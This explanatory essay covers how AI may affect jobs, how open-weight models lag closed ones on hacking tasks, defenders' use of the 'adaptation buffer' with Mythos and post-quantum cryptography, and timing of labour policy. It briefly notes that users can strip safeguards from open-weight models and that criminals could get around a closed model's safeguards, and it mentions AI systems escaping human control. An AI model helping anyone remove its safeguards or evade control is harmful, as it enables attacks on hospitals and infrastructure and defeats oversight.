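Jobs can grow in a sector that automates if lower prices bring in enough new customers. A simple formula shows how much demand has to respond:

J = m^(ε - 1)

Here J is employment and m is output per worker, each relative to its starting level, and ε is the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales rise when the price falls. The formula assumes that prices fall in line with the labour needed per unit of output.

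If AI raises output per worker by half, employment grows by 22% when the price elasticity of demand is 1.5 and falls by 18% when it is 0.5. The same technology can therefore create jobs in software, where people want many more programs, and destroy them in bookkeeping, where firms don't need extra sets of accounts just because they are cheaper.

Elasticity can also change. In the 19th century, machines eliminated most of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth, but cloth became so cheap that textile employment grew for more than a century. By the mid-20th century people had enough cloth, lower prices brought few extra sales, and employment fell. Bessen thinks something similar could happen to software, though not soon. Jobs could fall sooner if productivity rises further. If software output kept growing at 9.3% a year while output per developer grew by 12%, the number of developers would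 fall by more than 2% a year.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Relying on the first sectors to adopt AI as a warning can lead to a false alarm, if they decline but the rest of the economy doesn't follow, or a missed alarm, if they look healthy when other sectors are about to lose jobs.

The fall in software job adverts after 2022 looks partly like a false alarm. Indeed Hiring Lab found that occupations more exposed to AI lost more adverts between May 2022 and May 2026, but generally recovered more in the last of those years. Advising every student in early 2025 to avoid computing would have been too pessimistic about the occupation, though it may have been right for some students, since most of the new adverts are for senior roles.

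The first sectors to adopt a technology could do well even if jobs are later lost there or in other sectors. Employment in the textile industry grew for a century before it declined. Software could also fail to provide a warning if developers thrived by automating other people's work.

Some invented numbers show how much we can learn from one sector. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI will disrupt most office work within five years. If the disruption is coming, a sector that adopts AI early has an 80% chance of declining first. If it isn't coming, the sector still has a 40% chance of declining, for reasons such as interest rates or offshoring. A decline should raise our estimate of the chance of disruption from 20% to 33%, and no decline should lower it to 8%.

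If three such sectors all declined for independent reasons, the chance would rise to 67%. But if a single rise in interest rates could explain all three declines, the chance would stay close to 33%. Watching sectors with different customers and costs is therefore better than watching several technology industries.

### What would count as a warning for the whole economy?

Output matters as much as employment because a recession reduces both, while automation can raise output as jobs disappear. The table gives possible interpretations of several patterns.

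| Pattern | Most likely meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Jobs and output fall together in many sectors | A recession, though it may speed up automation |
| US jobs fall while the same jobs grow abroad | Offshoring, at least in part |
| Beginners' jobs fall but experienced workers' jobs and pay hold up | Firms are changing whom they hire |
| Output rises while jobs and pay fall in one occupation | AI is displacing workers there |
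| Output rises while experienced workers lose jobs and pay in several unlike sectors | A warning for the whole economy |

The last pattern would be more convincing if it included work that computers can't easily check and appeared in countries with different interest rates. It would be most serious if the occupations that displaced workers usually move into were shrinking too. As of late 2026, the evidence doesn't match this pattern. Software employment is still growing, US customer service has a competing explanation, and translation is a small occupation very close to what language models do.

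The trend is more worrying in a broader group of 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, that the Bureau expects AI to affect. Employment in these occupations fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while employment across the economy grew by 0.8%. Without medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with health care, employment in the group fell by 1.6% for the second year in a row. This decline is slow enough for many workers to retire or move to other work, but it would be serious if it sped up.

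The official figures would be slow to show a sharp fall. The Bureau published its May 2025 figures in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026), so a fall that began in the summer of 2025 wouldn't appear until spring 2027. Freelance rates and job adverts are noisier, but researchers can check them every month.

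## Does slow diffusion give time against dangerous uses?

Slow diffusion gives little time against deliberate misuse, because criminals and hostile states don't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI. Defenders instead have the time between the first AI system with a dangerous ability and the point when anybody can get one as good. For hacking skills, that was about half a year in 2026, and many hospitals, utilities and government agencies need much longer to update their systems.

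### Why do attackers move faster than defenders?

A ransomware gang, which locks an organisation's files and demands money, faces few of the obstacles that slow AI adoption in business. It needs only a capable model and the skill to use it.

A failed attack also costs the gang little, so the gang breaks even at a much lower success rate than a firm does. If a failed attack costs a hundredth of what a successful one earns, it breaks even at a success rate of about 1%. A model far too unreliable for a hospital to use could therefore already be useful to someone attacking the hospital.

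The same caution that delays a hospital's adoption of AI can also delay its security updates. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in November 2026 that "tech on the cheap" had left organisations exposed to AI that finds old weaknesses. According to NCSC's *Cyber chief*, the country faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

### What is an adaptation buffer?

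Some people who worry about misuse want governments to stop dangerous models from spreading at all. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts the danger but thinks an indefinite ban would fail. She points out that the cost of building the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. OpenAI's GPT-3 took an estimated $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

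Nuclear controls don't face this problem. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor note that nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which inspectors can track. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would have to watch a growing number of people, with declining success.

Toner instead proposes using the "adaptation buffer", the period between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can train the people who run power and water systems, plan how to recover from a large attack, or stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic.

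There are two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide release, and researchers can forecast the capability before it arrives:

B = f + l

The time available is B = f + l, where f is how far ahead people can clearly see the capability coming and l is the lag between the first model that has it and the first widely available one. If nobody foresees the capability and the lag is 6 months, B is 6 months. If tests give a year's notice and developers delay wide release by another 3 months, B is 21 months. A hospital that needs 18 months to replace old equipment would be ready only in the second case. Forecasting seems better to me, because no company controls when its competitors release their models.

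Toner doesn't promise that this will work. A new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Several threats could also arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. Toner limits the argument to misuse and is much less hopeful that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

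### What can society do with the time?

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from a new AI system to serious harm into five steps. The table shows a way to intervene at each step, using an AI-assisted attack on a power grid as an example.

| Step | How to reduce the harm | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development | Change what developers build | Train models to refuse harmful requests |
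| Diffusion | Limit who has access | Release the model in stages |
| Use | Avoidance: make harmful use harder or riskier | Agree with other countries to prosecute attackers |
| Initial harm | Defence: make the attack fail | Use AI to find and fix weaknesses |
| Impact | Remedy: limit the damage | Give hospitals backup power and practise restarting the grid |

Bernardi and colleagues reserve "adaptation" for avoidance, defence and remedy, none of which change the AI itself. These measures can keep working after the buffer ends, when limits on access no longer help. Backup power is also useful in a storm, so a government can justify paying for it even if the AI threat turns out to be small.

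The framework also includes a cycle in which society identifies and assesses a risk, chooses a response, puts it into practice, and measures whether it works. It defines resilience as the capacity to keep repeating this cycle. Each step takes time, so if a utility spends two months deciding whether a new capability threatens it and two more choosing a response, a six-month buffer leaves two months to carry it out.

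Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access to a model. This approach gives other people time to adapt and lets the developer see how early users behave. It resembles the cautious trial in Gans's model, which works best when adoption is hard to undo.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The lag is easiest to measure with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Developers can't monitor users of these models or withdraw them, and users can often remove their safeguards.

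*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open-weight models with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. AISI gave each model 70 security tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. It also ran models through a simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. It then looked for the earlier closed model that had done about as well as the open-weight one.

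GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the simulated network. That is a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Each run on the network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed model it matched.

The simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the intruder, so the results are weak evidence about well-defended targets. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

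Other estimates come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and from *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks.

| What the tests cover | Lag | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity, models to June 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
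| Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The gap between private and public benchmarks suggests that open models may do better on questions their developers could have seen, so the lag on general capability may be longer than it looks. The most recent estimate of the lag on security is 6 to 7 months. I wouldn't read a trend into the difference from AISI's estimate, because the tests differ.

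The buffer can also end before an open model catches up, if criminals steal a closed model or get around its safeguards. It can last longer if few of the people who could download a capable model have the skill or motive to attack anyone.

### Did defenders use their head start with Mythos?

In April 2026, Anthropic created its own buffer by giving Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected organisations that build or protect important software. It explained that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also appeared that month, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. If open models took 6 to 7 months to match them, the head start ended in October or November. The lag might be longer after jumps that large, and AISI warns that its estimate doesn't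 predict the lag in such cases.

Defenders used the time well to find flaws, but fixing them went more slowly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks, and Anthropic now considers checking, reporting and patching them to be the main constraint. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that "almost none" of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic wouldn't release details. He also disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

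That verdict came only about two months after the project began, and some partners did better. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model found in a similar scan. In June, Anthropic said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

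If AI finds 1,000 flaws in a software product in a month and the team can fix 100 a month, fixing them all takes ten months, which is longer than the current lag. Finding flaws faster doesn't help unless the team can tell which ones to fix first.

A fix also protects only the people who install it. Epoch AI reported in October that AI can turn published security fixes into working attacks before users receive the update. A browser usually updates itself, but a hospital may have to test a change before installing it on a medical device, so publishing the fix can start a new, much shorter buffer for the hospital.

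Access has since become wider and more formal. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals who qualify, while the company's general models block most security work. In November, when Anthropic released the current version, Mythos 5.2, it also invited biomedical research organisations to apply. A head start may help less in biology, because a new vaccine still has to go through trials.

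### Did defenders use the time in cryptography?

Large quantum computers could eventually break some of the cryptography that protects bank logins, private messages and much else. NIST, the US standards agency, has therefore approved "post-quantum" replacements. Several rely on problems involving mathematical structures called lattices, which researchers believe would be hard even for quantum computers to solve.

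On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results about lattices that one of its internal models had found, including a faster theoretical attack by quantum computers. Anthropic had shown the results to several outside experts on 16 November. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, concludes that the attack needs vastly more computation against the NIST standards than earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. The group expects the attack to improve, and advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards and to design systems so that they can replace one part quickly.

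NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards and told organisations to speed up the change. The NCSC had already told British organisations to keep to its existing timetable (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

A separate discovery that week was more urgent because it affects cryptography now in use. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had independently found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had reported them privately to the US government. The US National Security Agency then urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to switch faster. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that three US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

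The NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, agreed that there was no immediate threat. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the timetable isn't optional. The timetable still gives organisations until the end of 2030 to move their highest-priority systems.

Defenders were better prepared here than in the other cases, mainly because they had started early for a different reason, the threat from quantum computers. NIST began looking for post-quantum systems in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024. Whitehouse says post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people who use reputable services will get the rest of the upgrade automatically.

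The organisations that are usually slow are slow here too. US agencies have to replace older encryption by 2030, but NIST officials told CyberScoop that staff losses had slowed the testing of new products. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, moved their migration from several years away to the first half of 2027. Both companies have money and expert staff, but the change suggests that some long timetables reflect priorities as much as technical difficulty.

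For some secrets, the buffer may already be over. The NSA advisory reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. If an organisation switches at the end of 2030 and its records must stay secret for ten years, the old encryption has to hold until the end of 2040. Nobody outside the companies can judge how likely it is to hold that long, because they have kept their methods and discovery dates secret.

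### Does restricting access hold back defenders too?

Restrictions on dangerous models also block useful work, which Bernardi and colleagues call the "use-misuse tradeoff". In their example, preventing a model from discussing virology may make it harder for scientists to fight diseases. In June 2026 a US government order cut off access to Mythos 5, including for security teams. Constantin (2026) reports in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* that officials later allowed trusted defenders to regain access.

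Independent testers can also lose access to new models. AISI reportedly had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time Anthropic had left it out (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). That makes the buffer harder to use, because government forecasts of what attackers will soon be able to do depend partly on such tests.

Supporters of open models argue that defenders need them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes releasing dangerous capabilities openly, calls Delangue's claim overstated because a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.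 On safety, it didn’t*).

I think the reply is right for a short delay but weak for a long one. A developer that restricts a model too tightly can relax the rules later, as the US government did in June, but nobody can take back an open-weight model once it is released. But after a year or so, other developers will probably have matched the model, so the restriction will mostly affect people who obey it.

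A short delay does not help every defender. A small water company without access to Mythos gains nothing from the head start until its software suppliers send it fixes and someone there installs them.

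## How early must policy act?

Governments have to start work on a policy well before it is needed, because policies often take years to take effect. The European Union took more than five years to get from proposing an AI law to having the power to enforce it against developers of the most capable models. Politicians can pass a law much faster in a crisis, but putting it into practice still takes time. The best early measures are therefore those that take a long time to build and cost little if no crisis comes.

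### Where does the time go?

Before a policy has any effect, officials must notice a problem, enough people must agree that it needs a response, legislators must write and pass a law, and then agencies and firms must put it into practice.

Reaching agreement can take the longest. *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss*, by the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, notes that bipartisan US commissions have recommended basic improvements to unemployment insurance since 1980. Politicians may also wait on purpose. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reported in July that many senior House Democrats wanted to wait until the next Congress, when they expected to control the House, to publish legislative text on the most advanced AI.

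The EU's AI Act went through each stage at a normal pace.

| Stage | From | To | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | EU strategy on AI, April 2018 | European Commission's proposal, April 2021 | 3 years |
| Agreeing | Proposal | Political deal, December 2023 | 2 years 8 months |
| Legislating | Political deal | Act enters into force, August 2024 | 8 months |
| Putting into effect | Entry into force | Commission's powers over general-purpose models, August 2026 | 2 years |

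General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate them, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Some of that last delay was deliberate, because firms needed time to learn the rules and the Commission needed to hire staff. Two years weren't enough for other parts of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

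The US responded to the pandemic much faster. On 27 March 2020, sixteen days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, the president signed the CARES Act, which added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and opened them to self-employed people. The problem was obvious, since new unemployment claims had just jumped from under 300,000 a week to about 3 million.

But the states pay these benefits, and many ran them on very old computer systems. Congress chose a flat $600 largely because those systems couldn't calculate a percentage of each worker's old pay, so many people received more than they had earned. According to a June policy framework from Anthropic (2026), many states took months to set up the emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. The crisis cut the time needed to agree on and pass legislation from years to days, but the states still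 had to pay the benefits through their old systems.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Governments that start earlier have to legislate before anyone knows what the law should address. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change its course fairly easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, firms and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

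The EU faced both halves of the dilemma with the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose and had no rules for general-purpose models, because few people then expected them to matter so much. ChatGPT came out 19 months later. If the EU had passed the draft quickly, the law would have had no section on the most important kind of AI, so in this respect the slow negotiations helped.

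But by the time legislators added that section, there were European companies to protect. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and asked for codes of conduct instead. The final Act kept binding rules, but the delay had given opponents a reason to organise, as delay had with American cars.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily reverse, and looking hard for signs of having been wrong. This advice helps in choosing early actions, though it doesn't settle when to act. For example, a survey question is easier to drop than a new tax, because a programme soon comes to depend on the tax's revenue.

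### Economists disagree about the urgency

Korinek's claim that AI "may give us only a few years" to adapt accompanied "We Must Act Now", the three-point statement of 13 July 2026. According to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, the first point is that AI could become radically more powerful within ten years. The second is that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. The third calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and build institutions that steer it towards complementing people.

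The first signers included sixteen Nobel laureates, and nearly 2,000 people had signed within days. The signers include Cowen, who expects a slow take-off, and Daron Acemoglu, who has long doubted claims about AI and productivity. Axios attributes this range of views to the organisers keeping the text short and vague. Guggenheim quotes another signer, the Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz, who thinks the statement is too weak because it gives governments no principle to follow.

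The economist John Cochrane objected on X that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had "steered" the steam engine, and argued that the people who steered nuclear power destroyed it. His warning about steering is reasonable, but it has less force against the statement's call for research, or against preparations like faster benefit systems, which don't require anyone to know where AI is going.

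Korinek argues that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late", the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports. The "few years" is a judgement that neither Korinek nor the statement derives from a model. But the timing matters, because if AI's largest effects are four years away, a law that takes as long as the EU's AI Act did would be late even if a government proposed it tomorrow. With 25 years, the government could spend a decade studying the problem first.

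Many economists don't expect a large loss of jobs. The Wall Street Journal's *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (9 June 2026) covered 16 leading economists. By Platformer's count, eight expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net growth.

Near-term forecasts are also mild. In a 2026 panel run by Indeed Hiring Lab, 52% of economists thought AI would be at least a mild drag on US employment over the next year, 35% expected a net gain and 13% expected no effect. The panel's average forecast was for unemployment to rise only from 4.29% in July 2026 to 4.38% in June 2027. Semafor's *AI is not yet driving US job losses* (2026) cites an estimate by The Economist that AI had already created a million US jobs.

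These views conflict with the statement less than they seem to. No net change in jobs can mean that very little happens, or that eight million jobs disappear while eight million others appear. The second case would hurt many people, because workers have been slow to leave disrupted jobs in the past. Acemoglu told Guggenheim that AI could "definitely" do 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years and that the disruption would be huge, but he called it unrealistic that AI would do 40–50% of entry-level jobs within a couple of years.

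The surveys are a good reason not to plan only for mass unemployment. They are less useful for deciding whether to prepare for it, because five economists in 16 is a lot of support for the possibility of such a damaging outcome.

### Does resilience avoid the need to forecast?

Narayanan and Kapoor favour institutions that react quickly over ones that rely on forecasts, a position close to Collingridge's advice. In AI as Normal Technology, they support this position with recent failures to predict AI's social effects. They write that AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections hadn't happened when they wrote. They also say Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts for 2026 were very accurate about the technology but mostly got the direction of its social effects wrong, as Kokotajlo conceded.

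If building resilience is better than relying on forecasts, a government shouldn't spend heavily on training people for the jobs that a forecast says will survive. But resilience takes time to build. A state that wants to be able to change its benefits within a week of a surprise has to replace its old computers years earlier, which is a reason to start some work now.

Narayanan and Kapoor also accept the need for early warning. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which evaluates AI agents, into a system that reports when agents cross capability thresholds in particular fields. They describe this as measuring the present rather than predicting the future.

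People who disagree about the future can therefore agree on much of the preparation. Tawil calls for better data and for researchers to design and pilot wage insurance and training for occupations that are likely to shrink, such as customer service. The alarmed, the patient and "the excited", who expect AI to create more work than it destroys, could all support both steps.

### Which responses should come first?

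A government can weigh the cost of preparing for nothing against the benefit of being ready with the same break-even calculation as a firm deciding whether to leave AI unchecked:

p = F/(F + L)

Here F is the cost of the policy if the alarm is false, L is the net gain from having it ready if the alarm is true, and p is the probability of a true alarm at which preparing breaks even. If a better benefits system would waste $2 billion in a false alarm and gain $20 billion in a true one, it is worth building when the chance of a true alarm is above 9%. If a tax would cost $15 billion in a false alarm and gain the same $20 billion in a true one, the chance has to be above 43%. These figures are invented, but the ratio of F to L matters more than their size.

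The table compares four kinds of response. The lead times are rough guesses, based partly on the dates in recent bills and the experience of the pandemic.

| Response | Time before it helps | Cost if the alarm is false | US example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better data | Months to start, a year or two to show a trend | Low | AI Workforce PREPARE Act |
| Benefits that expand automatically | One to three years to pass the law and upgrade systems, then months | Low, since little extra money goes out until unemployment rises | Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act |
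| Retraining | Two to five years, including the training itself | Moderate | Tax credit for AI training |
| Taxes on automation | One to three years | Possibly high, if they slow useful AI | AI Tax and Work Protection Act |

Congress started with the cheaper responses to AI's effects on jobs. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, counts six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026, mostly about data and training. Broader and more expensive proposals followed later in 2026. None appears to have become law.

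The PREPARE Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor and federal forecasts of how automation affects occupations. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), the bill's sponsors promoted it at a July 2026 hearing, where experts said the biggest change might be in the tasks people do at work rather than mass unemployment. The Trump administration's 2025 AI strategy directed the Labor Department to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub.

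Researchers have to start collecting data early because they need a baseline from before a shock to see what changed. Even then, the data may not be good enough. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Slok's comparison of five measures of AI exposure. The measures disagree most about the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketers and tax preparers.

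Retraining is the most popular idea and one of the hardest to time. A House bill would give employers a tax credit for 30% of their spending on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee per year, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly's bill would charge AI companies to finance an "AI Horizon Fund" for job training and a stronger safety net, according to supporters' statements in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026).

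Anthropic reports that traditional government retraining has had uneven results, while shorter programmes linked to specific employers have raised incomes significantly. GovAI doubts that small pilots and grants could grow quickly enough if AI's effects came faster than those of past technologies. Acting on a false alarm would be moderately wasteful, because some training stays useful, but a programme that starts early has to guess which skills will be in demand when its students finish.

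Wage insurance doesn't require officials to forecast which occupations will grow, because workers choose their own new jobs. If a worker loses a $60,000 job and takes one that pays $45,000, the government might cover half of the difference, or $7,500 a year, for a limited time. Anthropic cites a US study in which such payments got people back to work and paid for themselves through lower benefits and higher tax revenue, though studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

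### How does a trigger work?

A trigger is a rule that starts a policy automatically when a published number reaches a set level. Legislators agree on the response in advance, so it doesn't have to wait for new legislation during a crisis. The United States has had a trigger for unemployment benefits since 1970, but Anthropic notes that it can start late and unevenly across states, and Congress has repeatedly passed emergency extensions on top of it.

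Several recent bills would improve on it. The *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), a Senate bill led by the Democrat Ron Wyden, has two main rules:

- **A level.** Unemployed people get 13 extra weeks of benefits when unemployment in their state or the whole country averages at least 5.5% over the latest three months of published data. This rises to 26 weeks at 6.5%, 39 at 7.5% and 52 at 8.5%.
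- **A rise.** Benefits also expand when the national three-month average is at least 0.5 points above its lowest level in the previous 12 months.

If unemployment rises steadily, the level rule takes effect after about this many months:

D = (T - u)/s + 1 + d

T is the threshold, u is the unemployment rate before the rise, and s is the monthly rise. The 1 accounts for the delay of about one month caused by averaging three months of data. The wait for publication, d, is also about one month. Suppose unemployment starts at 4% and rises by 0.25 points a month, a little faster than in the 2007–09 recession. It reaches the 5.5% threshold after six months, but the extra benefits start after eight.

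The table also includes a rule from a bill that Senator Brian Schatz was preparing in February 2026. According to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026), the rule would trigger a government-wide response when unemployment exceeds 5.5% for two quarters.

| Rule | Takes effect if unemployment rises 3 points a year | Takes effect if it rises 0.3 points a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average up 0.5 points from its 12-month low | Month 4 | Never |
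| Average at least 5.5% | Month 8 | Month 62 |
| Above 5.5% for two quarters | Month 13 | Month 67 |
| Average at least 8.5% | Month 20 | Month 182 |

Whether a trigger is late depends on when people need the extra benefits. If somebody loses a job in the first month and gets 26 weeks of regular benefits, those benefits run out in month 7, so the 5.5% rule leaves a gap of about a month and the rule based on a rise leaves none. Some states pay for as few as 12 weeks, which would widen the gap under the 5.5% rule to about four months. Wyden's bill therefore also required every state to pay for at least 26 weeks.

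The last column is more worrying for AI. If AI pushed unemployment up by only 0.3 points a year, the rule based on a rise would never take effect, and the 5.5% rule would take more than five years to do so. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, unemployment is only 4.6% in 2030 although cognitive employment has fallen by 4%, so probably neither rule would have taken effect by then. Graduates who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed.

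A lower threshold would catch a slow rise sooner but would also trigger action more often when nothing unusual was happening. For benefits, such a false start costs fairly little. Congress's improvised extensions in 2001 and 2007–09 compared well with common proposals for triggers, so the main reason to have a trigger is that Congress might not be able to agree next time.

Wyden's newer bill, the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), appeared on 23 October. According to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026), it would allow 52 weeks of benefits at 8.5% unemployment and give workers displaced by technology up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain. It would also create an allowance for people the existing system doesn't cover, such as gig workers. Blake thinks the bill is unlikely to get through the Republican-controlled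 Finance Committee.

Even if Congress had passed it that day, states would have had until January 2028 to start providing at least 26 weeks of payments. An automatic trigger removes the delay of reaching agreement and passing a law, but only if the law and the payment systems are already in place.

Better benefits also help only people who claim them. The Office of Senator Bennet (2024) cites official figures showing that only about one in four eligible workers applies, and that three in five of those who don't apply believe they aren't eligible. Longer benefits may not be enough either, because people given time to move still need jobs to move into. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* explains that the system was designed for temporary job loss, not for lasting changes in which jobs exist.

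Anthropic proposes larger government responses as unemployment rises. At about 5% unemployment, the government would prepare with measures such as wage insurance and savings accounts that give people a stake in the economy. At about 10%, it would expand income support and retraining, and could make firms slow job displacement. If unemployment rose above historical peaks, it might need new taxes and forms of redistribution.

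Designing these measures in advance is a good idea, but 10% unemployment is a late signal. Outside the pandemic, the US last reached that level in October 2009. If unemployment started at 4% and rose by a quarter of a point a month, it would take two years to reach 10%, and officials would only then begin to slow the displacement that had caused the rise. Anthropic also sells the technology that such rules would restrain, though it does want governments to watch other signals, including wages and workers' share of income.

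### Taxes on automation

Of the policy responses, taxes are the hardest to time. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the optimal tax rate is highest at the start of a disruption, when legislators are least sure that one is under way.

The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which three House Democrats introduced in August 2026, would use a trigger to get around this. Osmonbekov explains that while unemployment is 5% or lower, large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of the tokens (small units of text that models process) they sell or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. A company with $10 billion of AI revenue would owe at least $300 million. The rates would rise with unemployment, and the money would pay for jobs in areas such as housing and child care.

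Serena Booth, a computer scientist who supports the bill, argues that the tax will raise little revenue if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). That is true if AI fails commercially. But AI could also earn a great deal by helping people do their jobs better, and the companies would then pay the full 3% even though the predicted job losses never happened.

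Linking the AI tax rate to unemployment creates another problem, because unemployment rises for many reasons. The cause doesn't matter for benefits, since people who lose their jobs need money either way. But a fall in house prices could raise unemployment, and with it the tax, even if AI had displaced no workers. A rate that rose only when unemployment was high and workers' share of income was falling quickly would rise less often in downturns unrelated to AI, though it would probably also rise later when AI was the cause.
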